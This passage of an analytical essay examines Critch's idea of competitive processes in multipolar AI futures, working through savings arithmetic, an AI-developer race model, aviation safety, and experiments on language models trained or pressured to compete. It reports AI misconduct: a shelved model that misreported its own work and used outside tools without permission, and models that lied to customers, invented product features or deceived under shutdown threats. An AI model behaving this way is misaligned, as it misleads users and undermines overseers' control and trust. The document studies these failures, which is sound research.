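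Finally, the actors in the model don't gain at one another's expense, an assumption that favours Shulman. Suppose instead that one of 5 actors keeps its safeguard while the other 4 cut theirs, and it loses 20% of what it has to them. It then has a 60% chance of keeping the remaining 80%, which is worth 48% on average. If it cuts its safeguard too, it gets its 1% and a 50% chance of keeping everything, which is worth 51%. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy secretary of defense, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". In such a race, an honest adviser would tell each leader to cut the safeguard if the others were going to, and would tell all of them to sign a treaty. Shulman expected a handful of great powers to manage the treaty, and Critch wanted more researchers to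 work on how.

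## How fast competition displaces those who spend on human ends

The urgency of such a treaty depends partly on how quickly those who hold back lose ground. Critch expected them to lose a great deal. In his exchange with Christiano, he attributed the Production Web to a tendency for organisations that plan to use their resources only to acquire more to outcompete those that also pursue other goals, such as people having good relationships with their children.

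Christiano stated the simplest mechanism for this displacement, and Critch accepted it. People who spend part of their income have less to reinvest, so their wealth grows more slowly than other people's and their share of the total shrinks. Because this selection works through growth rates, it doesn't require anyone to change their mind or to go out of business, as Alchian's unprofitable firms do. Given enough time, those who reinvest everything will own nearly everything. Christiano's objection was about how long that takes.

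### What saving less costs

In his example, people save 99% of their income on average, he saves only 95%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. He estimated that his share of the world would fall by about half.

The fall is smaller than that if everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to savings. If someone saves a fraction *s* of their income and the average is *a*, their wealth then grows at *s*/*a* times the economy's rate. Once the economy has grown *G*-fold, their share of it equals their original share multiplied by *G* to the power of (*s*/*a* − 1). With Christiano's figures, the multiplier is 10,000 to the power of −0.04, or about 0.69. His share would halve only once the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

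The table applies the same formula to people who save less, again with an average of 99% and 10,000-fold growth.

| Share of income saved | Final share of the world, compared with the original share | Final wealth, compared with original wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 0.43 | 4,300 times |
| 75% | 0.11 | 1,100 times |
| 50% | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 25% | 0.001 | 10 times |

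"Competitive pressure" describes every row equally well. The cost of human ends determines whether the loss is modest or nearly total, and the agent-agnostic description omits that cost. Christiano put today's global savings rate at only 25%, so people who kept their present habits among rivals that reinvest almost everything would end up with a thousandth of their original share.

They would also be ten times richer. A shrinking share harms people mainly when they must bid against faster-growing rivals for things nobody can make more of. If the price of farmland rises 10,000-fold with the economy, a family with ten times its old wealth can no longer afford its farm.

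### Human ends that don't grow with the economy

The table assumes that people spend the same fraction of their income however rich they become. Christiano thought that a group could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life by spending a small fraction of what it owned at the start.

To check this with invented figures, suppose a group owns 1,000, earns 10% a year, and needs 5 a year to keep its people safe and comfortable. It can put 50 into a fund, spend the 5 that the fund earns each year, and reinvest everything else. Even if its rivals reinvest all their income, the group's share never falls below 95% of the original. If its people cost 50 a year, which is half its initial income, the group must put 500 into the fund and keeps half its share. Under the table's assumption, it would lose about 99% of its share by spending half of all future income.

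Living standards can rise too. If the group puts 100 into the fund and spends half of what the fund earns, spending starts at 5 and grows by 5% a year. After about 97 years, when the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group can spend more than a hundred times as much as at the start and still has about 90% of its original share.

This calculation works only if human needs don't become more expensive as the economy grows. Christiano considered whether keeping the environment fit for people could become very costly relative to GDP, but found no version of this plausible. Critch's story depends on some version of it, because farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out. The calculation also assumes that people own capital, which matters more if their labour stops earning anything.

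Christiano also relied on an older essay by Shulman about two civilisations that spread through space. The Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start spending on happiness. Until then, their probes need only carry some extra instructions. If this slows the probes by one part in a trillion, they will be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

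Shulman answered two objections. The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so even this tiny handicap need not become decisive, as it eventually would in an endless universe. Error-correcting codes can also keep the probes' goals from mutating as genes do, even though the probes copy themselves many times.

His strategy suits ends that can wait. Happy lives in distant galaxies can start billions of years late, but people who are already alive need food and air throughout the competition. The fund is the better model for them. Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run, but he thought organisations that ignored human values could gain a substantial lead in the early years of advanced AI.

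Shulman's argument assumes that agents with good values can copy whatever their competitors do and differ only in how they use the winnings. Christiano had named this the strategy-stealing assumption. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks it may well be false. Good agents may refuse to lie, have fragile human bodies to protect, or spend effort on keeping their values from drifting. Locusts might also burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which makes no sense for anyone who wanted to use the galaxy.

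### Taxes and war

Who owns what depends on taxes as well as savings rates. Christiano pointed out that taxes typically move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than is needed to offset the gap in his example. Suppose two groups each earn 100, and one saves everything while the other saves 95%. A transfer of about 2.6 from the first group to the second leaves both saving 97.4, so neither gains on the other. If the second group saves only half its income, the transfer has to be about 33.

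Companies could escape such taxes by moving to countries that don't impose them. Christiano expected those countries to gain ground even more slowly, and thought the usual losses of property in war would be much larger than the effect. He concluded that Critch's dynamics were "too weak to do anything before the end of time", unless single-agent alignment turned out to be hard. But his point about taxes doesn't hold in Critch's story, because governments there can no longer trace the companies' payments.

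War also weakens Christiano's argument, because it can make a small economic gap decisive. A bloc whose wealth has fallen to 0.69 of its rival's has lost less than a third of its relative position, but it may lose the rest if the rival attacks. How much this matters depends on whether defence is easier than attack. In a reply to Carlsmith, one commenter gave about an 80% chance that defence will mostly dominate in space, and estimated that leaving locusts completely unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. Nobody has evidence from space warfare to support such a figure.

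### A subculture that its rivals copy

Critch responded to the calculations by describing a slow cultural drift that he thought leaders might overlook. In his example, two competing cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A faction in A that puts efficiency first, A′, comes to dominate opinion there and makes A more productive, for example through fully automated companies. A starts to overtake and threaten B. By then A's leaders have too little power to suppress A′, so B lets a similar faction, B′, grow to keep up. The AI systems obey the members of both factions, who don't care whether humanity survives. Eventually these people also lose control, through carelessness or by choice.

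Critch said that each advantage would be too small to alarm regulators but that together, over time, they would not be tiny. However, small advantages take a long time to add up. If A′ companies begin with 1% of the economy and gain 2% a year on the rest, they need about 230 years to reach half. At 20% a year, they need only 25 years, but a gap that large would be much harder for regulators to overlook. AI could shorten both periods by speeding up growth, and it might slow the regulators' response relative to the economy.

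Copying can be faster. Critch expected people in B who wanted more influence to find it easiest to invest in A′ organisations or imitate them. If each company that uses A′ methods prompts one more to adopt them every two years, the share of companies using them rises from 1% to 64% in 12 years, even if none grows faster than the others. Critch added that A′ would have reason to persuade B that it wasn't going to take over.

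Christiano asked why A′ was better at gaining influence, since nobody would want to copy it if it weren't. He had already considered the likely reasons. A′ might be willing to use misaligned AI, but Critch had said that its technology was aligned with its members. A′ might also save more, but the difference looked too small to explain its advantage.

Another problem is that B can copy A′'s methods without copying its aims. A company can automate a factory just as A′ did and still pay for schools and hospitals out of the profits. B would adopt the aims too only if the methods don't work without them, or if the people who run the new factories gradually stop caring about anything else. Critch's story allows for the second possibility but doesn't explain why caring less would make the factories more productive.

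Carlsmith points out that when a race leaves everyone worse off than they need to be, everyone has a reason to agree to stop, but a locust has no such reason because it likes the race. A and B have that reason to stop and could sign a treaty to restrain A′, but A′ is closer to a locust. Critch's remedy of better bargaining between the cultures would therefore help only while their leaders could still enforce the result on A′. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require preventing locust-like values from gaining power, and warns that the control this takes could itself become tyrannical.

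### Groups whose members want the same thing

Christiano suggested another possible source of A′'s advantage, drawn from an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) begins by explaining why companies stop growing. A larger company can spread its fixed costs over more output, and monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number.

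Suppose each worker adds 100 to a company's output, and each pair of workers wastes 0.1 through misunderstandings and office politics. In a company of 1,000, the next worker adds 100 but creates 1,000 new pairs, which waste 100, so the company stops growing. If all the workers are AI systems that pursue the chief executive's goals, most of this waste disappears and the company can keep growing. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai sees no reason why copies of one system shouldn't control the whole economy if efficiency is all that matters. Some countries might foresee this, put all their productive resources under a single AI, and outcompete countries that refuse.

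Critch called this "a pretty important RAAP". It also extends a standard theory. Since Ronald Coase's work in 1937, economists have explained the size of firms by comparing the cost of organising work inside a company with the cost of buying the same work on the market.

The argument implies that uniform values are an advantage, whatever those values are. A company whose systems all want people to flourish saves as much on office politics as one whose systems all want output. Dai's example is a set of systems loyal to one person, who may or may not care about humanity. If every country can reorganise this way, none gains a lasting lead from it. Societies that keep many values would be at a disadvantage, which is a reason to worry about democracy but doesn't by itself imply that humans die out.

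Beren Millidge's talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) considers how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. Parts of the talk suggest that competition itself might select for friendship, play and curiosity, in which case pursuing those ends would be a competitive advantage. One critic doubted this because advanced AI systems could merge or copy themselves. Copies of one mind would have less use for the friendship that separate minds may need in order to trust each other.

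### American and Chinese widgets

Critch can apply Dai's argument to the Production Web only if the production-minded parts of rival cultures cooperate with each other better than the cultures do. Christiano's challenge about the American and Chinese widget industries targeted this step. In Dai's argument, the parts of a company share research, supply each other at cost and build infrastructure together because they all want the same result. The companies in the Production Web compete for profit and influence, so they lack this reason to help each other.

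Suppose an American widget maker has a method worth 10 to a Chinese rival, and sharing it would cost the American company 4 in lost sales. If it sells the method for 7, both companies gain 3. If it gives the method away, it loses 4 and grows more slowly than American companies that charge, so selection works against it. A government that wanted the United States to prosper would also have recommended the sale, so here competition rewards the industry for a deal that serves the country.

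A better candidate might be political. Suppose looser safety rules benefit each country's widget industry by 1 and harm each country's public by 3. When the American rules loosen, Chinese widget makers can tell their government that they will lose orders unless it loosens its rules too. If they succeed, the American companies can use that to argue for loosening the rules further. The two industries help each other grow without any deal, while both publics lose. This would answer part of Christiano's challenge, but an economist would recognise it as an externality combined with competition between governments, as in version 1c of the Production Web. It also doesn't explain why the owners would stop receiving their profits.

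The exchange ended without an agreed example. Critch said he planned to turn the main confusions in the thread into one or more new concepts for another post.

To settle the dispute in Critch's favour, someone would have to identify an advantage that comes from not caring about people and that a company with humane owners couldn't copy. It couldn't come from using less reliable AI, which Critch had ruled out, or from saving slightly more, which is too weak. The evidence could come from companies that use the same software and reinvest the same share of their income, but differ in whether their owners intend to spend the proceeds on people eventually. If both groups grow equally fast, Christiano is right. If the humane companies grow more slowly, the formula for savings applies whatever the cause. After a 10,000-fold expansion, they would have 0.69 of their original share if they grew at 96%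 of the average rate, and 0.01 if they grew at half the average rate.

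## AI developers racing on safety, in a model and in 2026

An AI company doesn't have to stop caring about people to get ahead of its rivals. It can simply spend less time on safety. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch lists companies racing to the bottom on safety standards as an instance of his concept, because any company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. He cites a model of such a race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. (Shulman is the same person who later argued in the comments that governments with truthful AI advisers would prevent Critch's disasters.)

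### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

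Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by going below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore gains nothing by undercutting as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

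So the leader can set its safety at *d*/*e*, capped at 1, and still win. With a lead (*d*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for any number of teams, with *d* as the gap between the top two.

They suggest that real teams might get there gradually, with each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts. This is a control loop of the kind Critch describes, but it usually stops before safety reaches zero. Safety falls that far only if no team is ahead.

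The formula gives the safest of several stable results. If the follower in the first example sets its safety at 0.1, the leader has to lower its own to 0.3 to stay ahead (assuming ties go to the leader). The follower gets 0.15 by losing and would get less than 0.1 by winning, so it has no reason to change. Any safety level for the leader between 0.2 and 0.4 is stable in the same way. A leader that expects a reckless rival may therefore take more risk than the rival's real interests require.

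### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and *µ* to calculate the average danger. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins the race more than risk-taking does. They compare three cases that differ in what the teams know when they choose their precautions.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds danger to the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). More teams mean less safety, because each team bears less of the danger it adds.

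With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If *µ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

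Danger also does not always increase as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, contrary to the paper's abstract. Ignorance is always safest, but when skill counts for little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.25, the chance of disaster is 73% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is far ahead can take precautions that it would otherwise drop.

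Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They also suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. In some conditions they would have teams keep their capabilities secret, though they note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

Renaming the teams changes nothing in this model, so the race is agent-agnostic in the weak sense that participants can trade places. But halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety, up to a maximum of 1, and there is no disaster if the enmity is no greater than the lead. The race therefore depends on what the teams want and how able the best two are. An analyst who knew only that competition was eroding safety could not tell whether the risk of disaster was 20% or 67%.

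The disaster is also a failure of single-agent alignment, since it happens when the winning team's own AI goes wrong. A method that made AI safe without slowing any team down would end the danger, regardless of how many teams there were or how hostile they were to each other. Competition determines how much speed the teams are willing to give up for safety.

### A team that holds back

Critch's description combines two claims that are separate in the model: that a company that keeps its standards falls behind, and that the outcome is the same without that company.

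In the first example, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader publicly raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.6, the follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth 0.4 to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth 0.3, so it overtakes. The leader has given up its victory, and the chance of disaster is still 60%. In this case the process is as robust as Critch suggests.

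If the leader instead commits to complete safety, the follower still overtakes it, but only needs to lower its own safety level to just below 0.8. Because a rival that wants to win cuts only as many precautions as it has to, the leader's restraint reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. The leader gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as it would have got by winning at a safety level of 0.4.

Restraint by the follower works even better. If the follower binds itself to complete safety, the leader can take every precaution and still finish first. Nobody dies, and the follower gets 0.5 instead of 0.2. But once the leader was taking every precaution, the follower would be tempted to break its promise, because it could win with a safety level of almost 0.8. The promise therefore has to be enforceable, for example through an inspector who can stop a launch, but it doesn't require an agreement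 between the two teams. A third team close behind would weaken the effect, and a follower with enmity of 1 would have no reason to make the promise.

### Safety competition in aviation

The same post cites work by Will Hunt, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, on aviation, where competition affects safety differently. Airlines operate on very thin margins and aircraft manufacturers compete directly with one another, so the industry faces the pressure that an observer using Critch's concept would look for. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020), which summarizes Hunt's study, reports a gentle race to the top and little evidence that competitive pressure will overwhelm safety as the industry adopts AI. Companies had started with uses such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes, and had not given AI full control of a flight. Preliminary findings suggest that military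 aviation was even more cautious, which is some evidence against the view that armed forces will automate whatever they can.

Hunt gave an example in Fortune (2020) from aviation, where missing regulation slowed companies down. Andy Taylor, an air traffic controller at Heathrow, wanted AI to take over the simple task of noticing when a plane has cleared the runway. His biggest obstacle was the lack of safety rules for AI. Aircraft certification traditionally examines every possible input and output, which is not feasible for systems that may react differently to tiny changes in their input. Manufacturers and air traffic companies knew that new rules were coming and were reluctant to invest in products that might not comply.

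Part of the explanation is that an accident hurts both the company responsible and its competitors. Boeing paid large fines and lost contracts after two 737 MAX crashes. A crash also frightens passengers away from other companies' planes. Gupta describes an Airbus advertisement which implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's. Airlines didn't want passengers thinking about which planes might crash, and they objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew the advertisement.

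Suppose a manufacturer can save $1 million by skipping a test, and that skipping it adds one percentage point to the chance of a crash. If a crash would cost the company $200 million, skipping the test costs it $2 million on average, so it runs the test. But if the company is worth only $50 million, it can't lose more than that, so the expected cost falls to $0.5 million and it skips the test, however many people a crash would kill. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is much worse for an AI company whose product could kill everyone, since nobody would be left to collect a fine, and no fine could approach the damage.

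The 737 MAX is also a warning about the race to the top. Boeing developed the plane to compete with a new Airbus model, and 346 people died before regulators grounded it. The penalties may have made the next plane safer, but they came after the deaths, and an industry can learn this way only if someone survives its disasters.

Competition between governments can also loosen or tighten rules. In what Gupta calls the Delaware effect, companies incorporate in states with lenient rules. In the California or Brussels effect, companies encourage governments to adopt stricter ones. The countries in version 1c of the Production Web follow the first pattern, but the concept of an agent-agnostic process doesn't explain why they couldn't follow the second. Aviation's high standards are robust to changes of pilot, airline and chief executive, so they count as one of Critch's good processes. To predict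 which kind of process an industry will have, an analyst needs to know who is harmed by accidents, how soon accidents happen, and whether anyone can certify a product before it is sold.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

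OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, but dropped the release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

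If companies that keep their standards fall behind, and companies can't accept falling behind, we would expect OpenAI to have released the model. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, which is what customers pay for. In Critch's story, boards tell their AI managers to stop checking in. OpenAI also had a system that checked in less and got more done, but the company treated the missing check-ins as a defect.

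However, a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Customers don't want software that misreports its own work, and a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue had made another incident more damaging. OpenAI could also wait because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two further models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

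Suppose a company that put safety first would always shelve a model this unreliable, and a company indifferent to the public would do so half the time, for its customers' sake. The news should then double the odds that OpenAI puts safety first, which is useful evidence but far from conclusive. Shelving a model that served its users perfectly but endangered everyone else would be much stronger evidence.

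Whether the episode fits Critch's concept depends on which outcome the process is supposed to reach. If the outcome is increasingly capable AI, the decision may only have delayed it. Zeff reports that OpenAI planned to work on the safety of future models instead, and expected them to be more capable still. If the outcome is declining safety standards, the episode counts against the concept, because OpenAI gave up a release to keep its standard. But OpenAI sets its own standard, so outsiders would have to compare that standard over several releases to know whether competition is lowering it.

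### Rivals who want to slow down together

Earlier in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI still launched three models that month. Critch's account and a prisoner's dilemma both predict that people will carry on like this with something they would all prefer to slow down. A more cynical reading is that leaders lose nothing by asking for a slowdown that would also bind their rivals.

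In 2021 Critch named antitrust law as an obstacle to such an agreement. The law is strict for good reason. Competitors who agree to delay their products are restricting supply, as a cartel does.

In the race model, an enforceable agreement on complete safety would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5, and remove a 60% risk to everyone else. But the executives who negotiated it could also agree to delay harmless products and keep prices high, and customers would have trouble distinguishing that from an agreement on safety.

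A legal obstacle would explain a bargaining failure, but it is little evidence that the race is robust. If the law prevents a deal, a government can remove that obstacle without changing the companies, their owners or the technology. The law also doesn't prevent a company from binding itself, which can be enough in the race model.

Critch's collaborator Gilbert, writing as tkgilbert, suggested nearly the opposite remedy, that AI might require more antitrust enforcement. Both men were using the same concept, so it can't settle whether competition law should be looser or tighter. The race model gives Critch's side some support, because fewer teams usually means less danger in the model. But it leaves out Gilbert's concerns about what a monopoly might do to its customers or to a government that tried to control it.

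Companies can also cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down. Gupta notes that aviation companies help make their whole industry safer by being open about their mistakes, and that Hunt's study recommends that regulators encourage companies to share information about system failures. AI companies could share this information without delaying any product, but sharing it wouldn't stop them from undercutting each other on safety.

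An agreement to slow down may not include every company. In a version of the race with a third team 0.3 behind the leader, only the first two teams can make a pact. If they commit to complete safety, the third team wins with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 30%. But the leader would refuse this pact because its payoff would drop from 0.4 to 0.35. If the two teams commit to a safety level of 0.6 instead, the third team gains nothing by undercutting them, the leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%. Both members are then better off than without a pact. A partial agreement can therefore reduce the risk, but the strength of the best outsider limits how much safety its members will accept.

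### Whether individuals are replaceable

If a process reaches the same outcome no matter which agents carry out its steps, one person's refusal to take part does not change that outcome. This bears on whether someone who works at an AI company and worries about safety should stay or leave.

Economists have a standard way to estimate how replaceable a worker is. When someone leaves, the employer has to offer slightly more pay to attract a substitute, and may therefore hire fewer people. Suppose a 1% rise in pay makes companies want *a*% fewer researchers and brings *b*% more into the field. Each departure then reduces the number employed by *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are both 1, two departures reduce employment by one researcher. With *a* still at 1, it takes four departures if *b* is 3, because many people are waiting to enter. If *b* is 0.2, because the skills take years to learn, each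 departure reduces employment by about 0.83 of a researcher. Complete replaceability, which a strictly agent-agnostic process would require, is the extreme case in which *b* is unlimited.

This calculation assumes that the substitutes are just like the people they replace. But safety-minded staff may be replaced by people who worry less, and the effect then depends on how many leave at once. Suppose ten people test each new model, and each has a 20% chance of raising a serious objection to a dangerous one. The chance that at least one objects is 89%. If one tester leaves and the replacement has only a 5% chance of objecting, it falls to 87%. If all ten are replaced by such people, it falls to 40%. One tester leaving would therefore make little difference, but all ten leaving would cut the chance of an objection by more than half.

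The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra began with such objections, which researchers raised during internal testing. Gilbert's version of the concept, in which roles explain more than particular people do, partly fits this case. A company with no one in the role of tester would probably have released the model. But a single case can't show whether a different head of safety would have made the same decision.

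Leaving could make sense whether or not staff are replaceable. A researcher the company can easily replace loses no influence by leaving and may do more good elsewhere. One who is hard to replace can slow the company down by leaving, but may also remove one of the few people who would have objected to a dangerous release. A study could provide better evidence than a single case by comparing how companies test and release models before and after they lose many safety staff, using companies that kept theirs as a control.

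In the race model, the effect of a departure depends on which company loses the worker. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If departures slow the leader and cut its lead to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the same people leave the follower instead, the lead grows to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If both companies slow down equally, the lead stays at 0.2 and the chance of disaster stays at 60%, although everyone has more time before the race ends.

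## Language models trained to compete for customers, votes and attention

Researchers can't rerun the race between AI companies with different companies in it, but they can put language models in a small market and change either the market or the models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, the closest experiment to a direct test of Critch's idea, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences and then checked whether the models had become less honest.

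### How the training worked

In the experiment, a model wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. El and Zou instructed it to be persuasive but faithful to the source. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The model wrote two drafts for each product, candidate or article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, each with a short biography, who read both drafts, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the draft that most of the audience preferred. The second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts, so that it could learn which parts of a pitch had worked.

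Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the audience's choices. GPT-4o measured dishonesty by checking the pitches for unfair or deceptive selling, and the speeches and posts for numbers missing from the source.

| Task | Model | Training | Gain in win rate (points) | Dishonest messages before | After |
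|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
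| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The two models' results agree on sales and elections but not on social media, where invented numbers more than doubled in Qwen's posts and became rarer in Llama's. Qwen's sales pitches also became more deceptive but won almost no extra customers.

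GPT-4o also checked the speeches for populist language and the posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. Both became more common for each model under each training method. For example, the share of Qwen's speeches containing populist language rose from 26.7% to about 30%, though a speech can be populist without being dishonest.

Most of the changes are small. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. Chance could easily produce a difference of ten. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. If the messages are treated as independent samples, only three of the 20 changes exceed twice their standard error: the two increases in invented numbers in Qwen's posts and the decrease in Llama's. But 18 of the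 20 changes are increases, so a small general tendency towards worse conduct is plausible.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often in every task, but only 13 of the 20 measures of bad conduct rose. Populism and deceptive selling rose every time, while encouragement of unsafe acts fell on average. The gain in popularity was therefore more robust to a change of audience than the increase in bad conduct.

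A simple selection model explains part of this. If 1.66% of Qwen's drafts contain an invented number, about 3.3% of pairs have at least one such draft. Even if that draft always won, only about 3.3% of the posts Qwen was trained to imitate would contain one. After training, though, the rate was 4.0% or 4.8%, depending on the method. Perhaps audiences preferred specific detail, and training made Qwen add it even when its sources lacked it.

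### Whether a rival did the work

During training, each draft competed only with another draft from the same model. No second company trained a model in response, so there was no race in which each side's changes could push the other further. A monopolist could train its model the same way by showing pairs of advertisements to a focus group. El and Zou didn't run a control in which each person saw only one pitch and decided whether to buy. They also didn't train a model on randomly picked drafts, which would show how much change came from the training itself.

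Their result therefore fits a single-agent explanation equally well. Rewarding a model for approval encourages whatever earns approval, including false claims if the audience likes them and can't check them. An analyst could predict this without the concept of agent-agnostic processes, and could suggest penalising false claims during training. Better single-agent alignment would also prevent the harm, since the instructions asked for faithful messages and a model that reliably followed instructions wouldn't invent a product's features.

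Models can be dishonest even without a rival. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents. Each model first answered a neutral question, to check that it could correctly state what the customer was entitled to, such as a refund. It then received a private business goal that favoured refusing, but no instruction to lie. GPT-5.5 never lied, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about 53% of cases, and the average across all the models was about 24%.

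The same study has something close to the control that El and Zou lacked. Training that rewarded outcomes favourable to the company, with no rival involved, did not significantly increase lying. This is some evidence that a commercial reward alone doesn't always corrupt a model, but the training runs were small and rewarded different behaviour from El and Zou's.

Other evidence suggests that competition doesn't make models lie more than other pressures do. In the games of *Lying to Win* (2026), telling models what counted as losing raised their rate of deception from zero to at most 1.28%. Threatening to shut them down raised it to 26.72% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 42% for Qwen-3-235B, but GPT-4o still never deceived. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), where reputation was the only restraint on sellers, deception was broadly similar whether the pressure came from a price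 war, higher platform fees or debt.

### The same models in different markets

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied competition more directly, by controlling how many sellers offered the same product. Four models wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Sellers with a distinctive product invented almost no features, while sellers in crowded markets invented many. This is better evidence that competition matters than anything in *Moloch's Bargain*.

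In the same study, models told to be honest still invented 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure. This result is weaker than it looks because the pressure consisted of further instructions. One version told the model that its only objective was to beat its competitors, and another told it to "ignore generic disclaimers". The test therefore partly measured which of two conflicting instructions the model followed.

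Yang and colleagues also tested a penalty in which customer complaints lowered a seller's reputation and therefore its sales. The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They invented features much less often only when each seller also received a note, after its score dropped, saying that its last change had hurt it. With a version of the note that stayed in place, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two worst models. An economist who assumed that sellers respond to payoffs would have expected the penalty to work without a note.

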